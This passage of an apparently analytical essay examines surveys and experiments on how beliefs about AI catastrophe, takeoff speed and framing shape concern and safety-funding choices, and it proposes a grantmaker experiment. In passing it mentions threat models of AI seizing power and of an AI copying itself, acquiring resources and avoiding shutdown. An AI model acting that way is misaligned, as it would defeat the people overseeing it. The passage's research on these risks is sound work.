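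*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in Billet's survey, people who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. So expecting the end soon didn't go with giving up, at least on average. People who thought humans would bring about the end also took the risks more seriously, while those who thought God would were less willing to support extreme action. This fits the contrast between premillennialists, who neglected reform, and nuclear campaigners, who worked on treaties and hotlines. Almost everyone who fears an AI catastrophe expects humans to cause it by building AI, so the survey gives little reason to think that this fear makes people fatalistic.

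People who felt they had some influence over the end of the world, and people who thought it would turn out well, were more willing both to tolerate risks and to support extreme action. Billet and colleagues found it puzzling that anyone would want drastic measures against an end they welcomed, and the pattern remained after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. Some founders of AI companies would recognise that description, but the survey did not recruit them.

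The measure of extreme action doesn't separate one-shot from incremental work, since a tenth of US output, roughly $3 trillion a year, could pay for either a worldwide halt to AI or an enormous number of safety inspectors. Only about 280 people answered questions about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI. Beliefs about the end of the world explained only about 15 per cent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, though that is respectable for a survey of this kind. Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, but because they didn't assign the beliefs, an anxious temperament might still produce both the belief and the support for drastic measures.

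### Attention and allocation

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, as critics of the AI safety field often say. In three online experiments with 10,800 people altogether, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

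This is the strongest experiment on AI discussed so far, because the groups were large and participants were randomly assigned what to read. It is strong evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines crowd out other worries. Spending years in a community that constantly discusses superintelligence might have a different effect, but that experience would be hard to reproduce in an online experiment.

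It also measures concern, which doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Someone who rates catastrophe at 5 out of 10 and job losses at 8 can read an article and raise the 5 to a 7 without changing the 8. But if a foundation with $10 million for grants gives $2 million more to alignment theory, it has to cut other grants by $2 million unless it raises its total.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result and argues that people who start to worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about the others too. That may be true of the public, and funding for work on all of these dangers may grow too if alarm attracts new donors. But Loi and colleagues' complaint that long-term risks get "outsized resources" concerns how donors divide their money, and donors could favour those risks even if everyone who reads the news still cared about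 bias.

Hoes and Gilardi also compared existential risk with present harm, which is different from comparing one-shot with incremental work. For example, a laboratory that checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is doing incremental work against a catastrophe. A donor who read the headlines about catastrophe might reasonably give it more money.

Work on messaging has the same limitation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public better than warnings about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. A charity could use this advice to word an advertisement, but it doesn't show where the charity would spend the money it raised.

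A few experiments ask people to divide a budget. Elga and colleagues (2025) gave participants a hypothetical $100 million to spend on preventing several disasters. For each disaster, participants knew the chance of surviving it with no spending and how much the whole budget would raise that chance. The aim was to survive all of them, so the best allocation was the one that maximised the product of the separate chances. Suppose the chances of surviving two disasters are 50 and 80 per cent, and spending the whole budget on either would raise its chance by 20 percentage points. Spending everything on the more dangerous one gives a 56 per cent chance of surviving both (0.7 × 0.8). An even split gives 54 per cent, and spending everything on the other gives 50 per cent.

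On average, participants' allocations differed from the best ones. So people don't simply calculate the answer, even when an experimenter gives them every probability, and the wording of a problem could affect how they divide the money. Researchers could adapt Elga's design to test this for AI safety funding.

### What experts disagree about

If experts' beliefs about AI changed easily, researchers could watch whether their funding preferences changed too. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 participants to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. Some were worried experts, and the others were sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried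 group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap on average. Both groups still had some reason to want this kind of testing, which is incremental work.

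The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, against 40 per cent for the worried group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes this as one of the project's most thought-provoking results. The sceptics accepted that the change might be enormous and very harmful, so much of the dispute was about how soon it would come. Such a sceptic could reasonably want to spread AI safety funding over generations. But the participants were estimating risks rather than dividing a budget, and 22 people are too few to represent either side.

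Between December 2024 and March 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 replied (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). An area's promise was the product of its two average scores. The table shows some of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank.

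| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.4 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.1 |
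| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 |

Six of the top ten areas were tests for dangerous abilities. Research that might lead to a mathematical guarantee of safety ranked much lower. AI safety experts therefore seem to prefer incremental work.

The wording of the questions explains some of this. O'Brien and colleagues say they wanted to know the value of a modest extra grant rather than a "grand-challenge" bet, and few people would expect $10 million to produce a complete solution to alignment in two years. The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so an area got no extra credit for preventing extinction. The same questions also lowered the scores of some plainly incremental work. Respondents thought access control was nearly as important as anything on the list, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much there.

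Individual ranks are also fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it the highest score. Respondents chose which areas to rate, so they could favour their own.

The disagreements may be more informative than the ranking. Twelve people rated verifiable architectures, which aim to make an AI's safety provable, and they disagreed more about it than respondents did about any other area. The standard deviation of their scores was about 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability, on a five-point scale. Respondents largely agreed about monitoring agents. Perhaps people who expect an abrupt takeoff gave provable safety a 5 and people who expect a gradual one gave it a 2, but the split could equally be between people who think the mathematics can work and people who don't. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask about takeoff or timelines, so their data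 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other surveys have addressed the question indirectly. FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with specialists about how AI might cause a disaster and what people should do about it. Most worried about AI seizing power, while some stressed extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Their remedies included technical solutions, regulation and a basic science of AI. The summary lists the dangers and the remedies separately, so a reader can't tell which specialists wanted which remedy. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a much larger exercise with 272 experts, but they ranked risks rather than ways of reducing them.

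No published result seems to relate a person's expectations about takeoff or timelines to the safety work they would fund. Adding two questions to the next expert survey would be an easy start, but it would not show whether the expectation shaped the preference or the reverse.

### An experiment with grantmakers

A better test would give grantmakers the same proposals and randomly vary which future it asks them to assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants barely changed their minds after weeks of argument, so it makes more sense to ask people to suppose a scenario is true than to try to persuade them of it.

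An experiment could give each grantmaker a hypothetical $50 million to allocate among twelve proposals. Six would be one-shot, such as a theory of alignment or a campaign for a worldwide halt, and six would be incremental, such as a testing laboratory or an office that collects accident reports. People who don't know the experiment's purpose would classify the proposals beforehand. The two sets would need similar costs, equally good teams and similar lead times. Otherwise, a preference for work that finishes quickly could look like a preference for incremental work.

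In both scenarios, AI far beyond any human would exist by the end of 2036 and would change the world by the same amount. Roughly human-level AI appears three months before that in the abrupt version and six years before it in the gradual one. Because the researchers want to vary this gap, they couldn't hold both dates fixed. They would also need versions in which everything happens twenty years later, to measure how much of any effect comes from how soon the AI arrives.

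Experiments should vary the wording of the scenario separately from whether the change is abrupt or gradual. Half the participants would read a plain description, and the other half would read the same facts presented as humanity's final test, with utopia or extinction to follow. After dividing the money, all participants would estimate how many serious failures people would have time to learn from. If their answers didn't differ between the abrupt and gradual versions, the scenarios would have failed to change their expectations.

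If grantmakers gave more to one-shot work under the abrupt scenario and the wording had no effect, the rival explanation that belief in an abrupt takeoff is enough would seem right. If the dramatic wording changed what they funded while the facts stayed the same, that would be the clearest support yet for the hypothesis. It would also reflect somewhat poorly on the grantmakers' judgment, since the wording gave them no reason to change their estimate of what each project could achieve.

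Grantmakers might instead move money towards testing and security in the abrupt scenario, because they want defences in place before the event. That would count against the hypothesis, at least for this group. If only the date mattered, they would probably drop slow projects of both kinds, since these might not finish in time. If they divided the money the same way in every scenario, they might be funding whatever they already thought good, or they might have ignored instructions to imagine a future they didn't believe in. The question about learning from failures would only partly help to distinguish these two explanations, because a person can answer it correctly and still divide the money out of habit.

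The small number of grantmakers seriously limits what the experiment could detect. Suppose 60 take part, 30 in each scenario, and the share they give to one-shot work has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 20 × √(2/30), or about 5 points, and the effect would have to be about 14 points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If all 60 divided the money under both scenarios, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the experiment would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 6.5 points. But people who see both scenarios can guess what the researchers are looking for, so it would be wise to analyse their first answers separately too.

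Another weakness is that the money is hypothetical. Augenblick and colleagues dealt with this by making some choices count, and a funder could do the same by drawing one participant at random and paying out the division they chose. This would work for the test of wording, because both groups would have the same facts about the real world, but not for the takeoff scenarios. A grantmaker spending real money will sensibly spend it on the future they actually expect, whatever the experimenter has asked them to imagine.

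The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has evaluators who recommend grants, and it could ask them to do the exercise once under an assigned scenario before they make their real recommendations. A dozen people would be far too few for a firm result, but several funders could use the same proposals and pool the answers.
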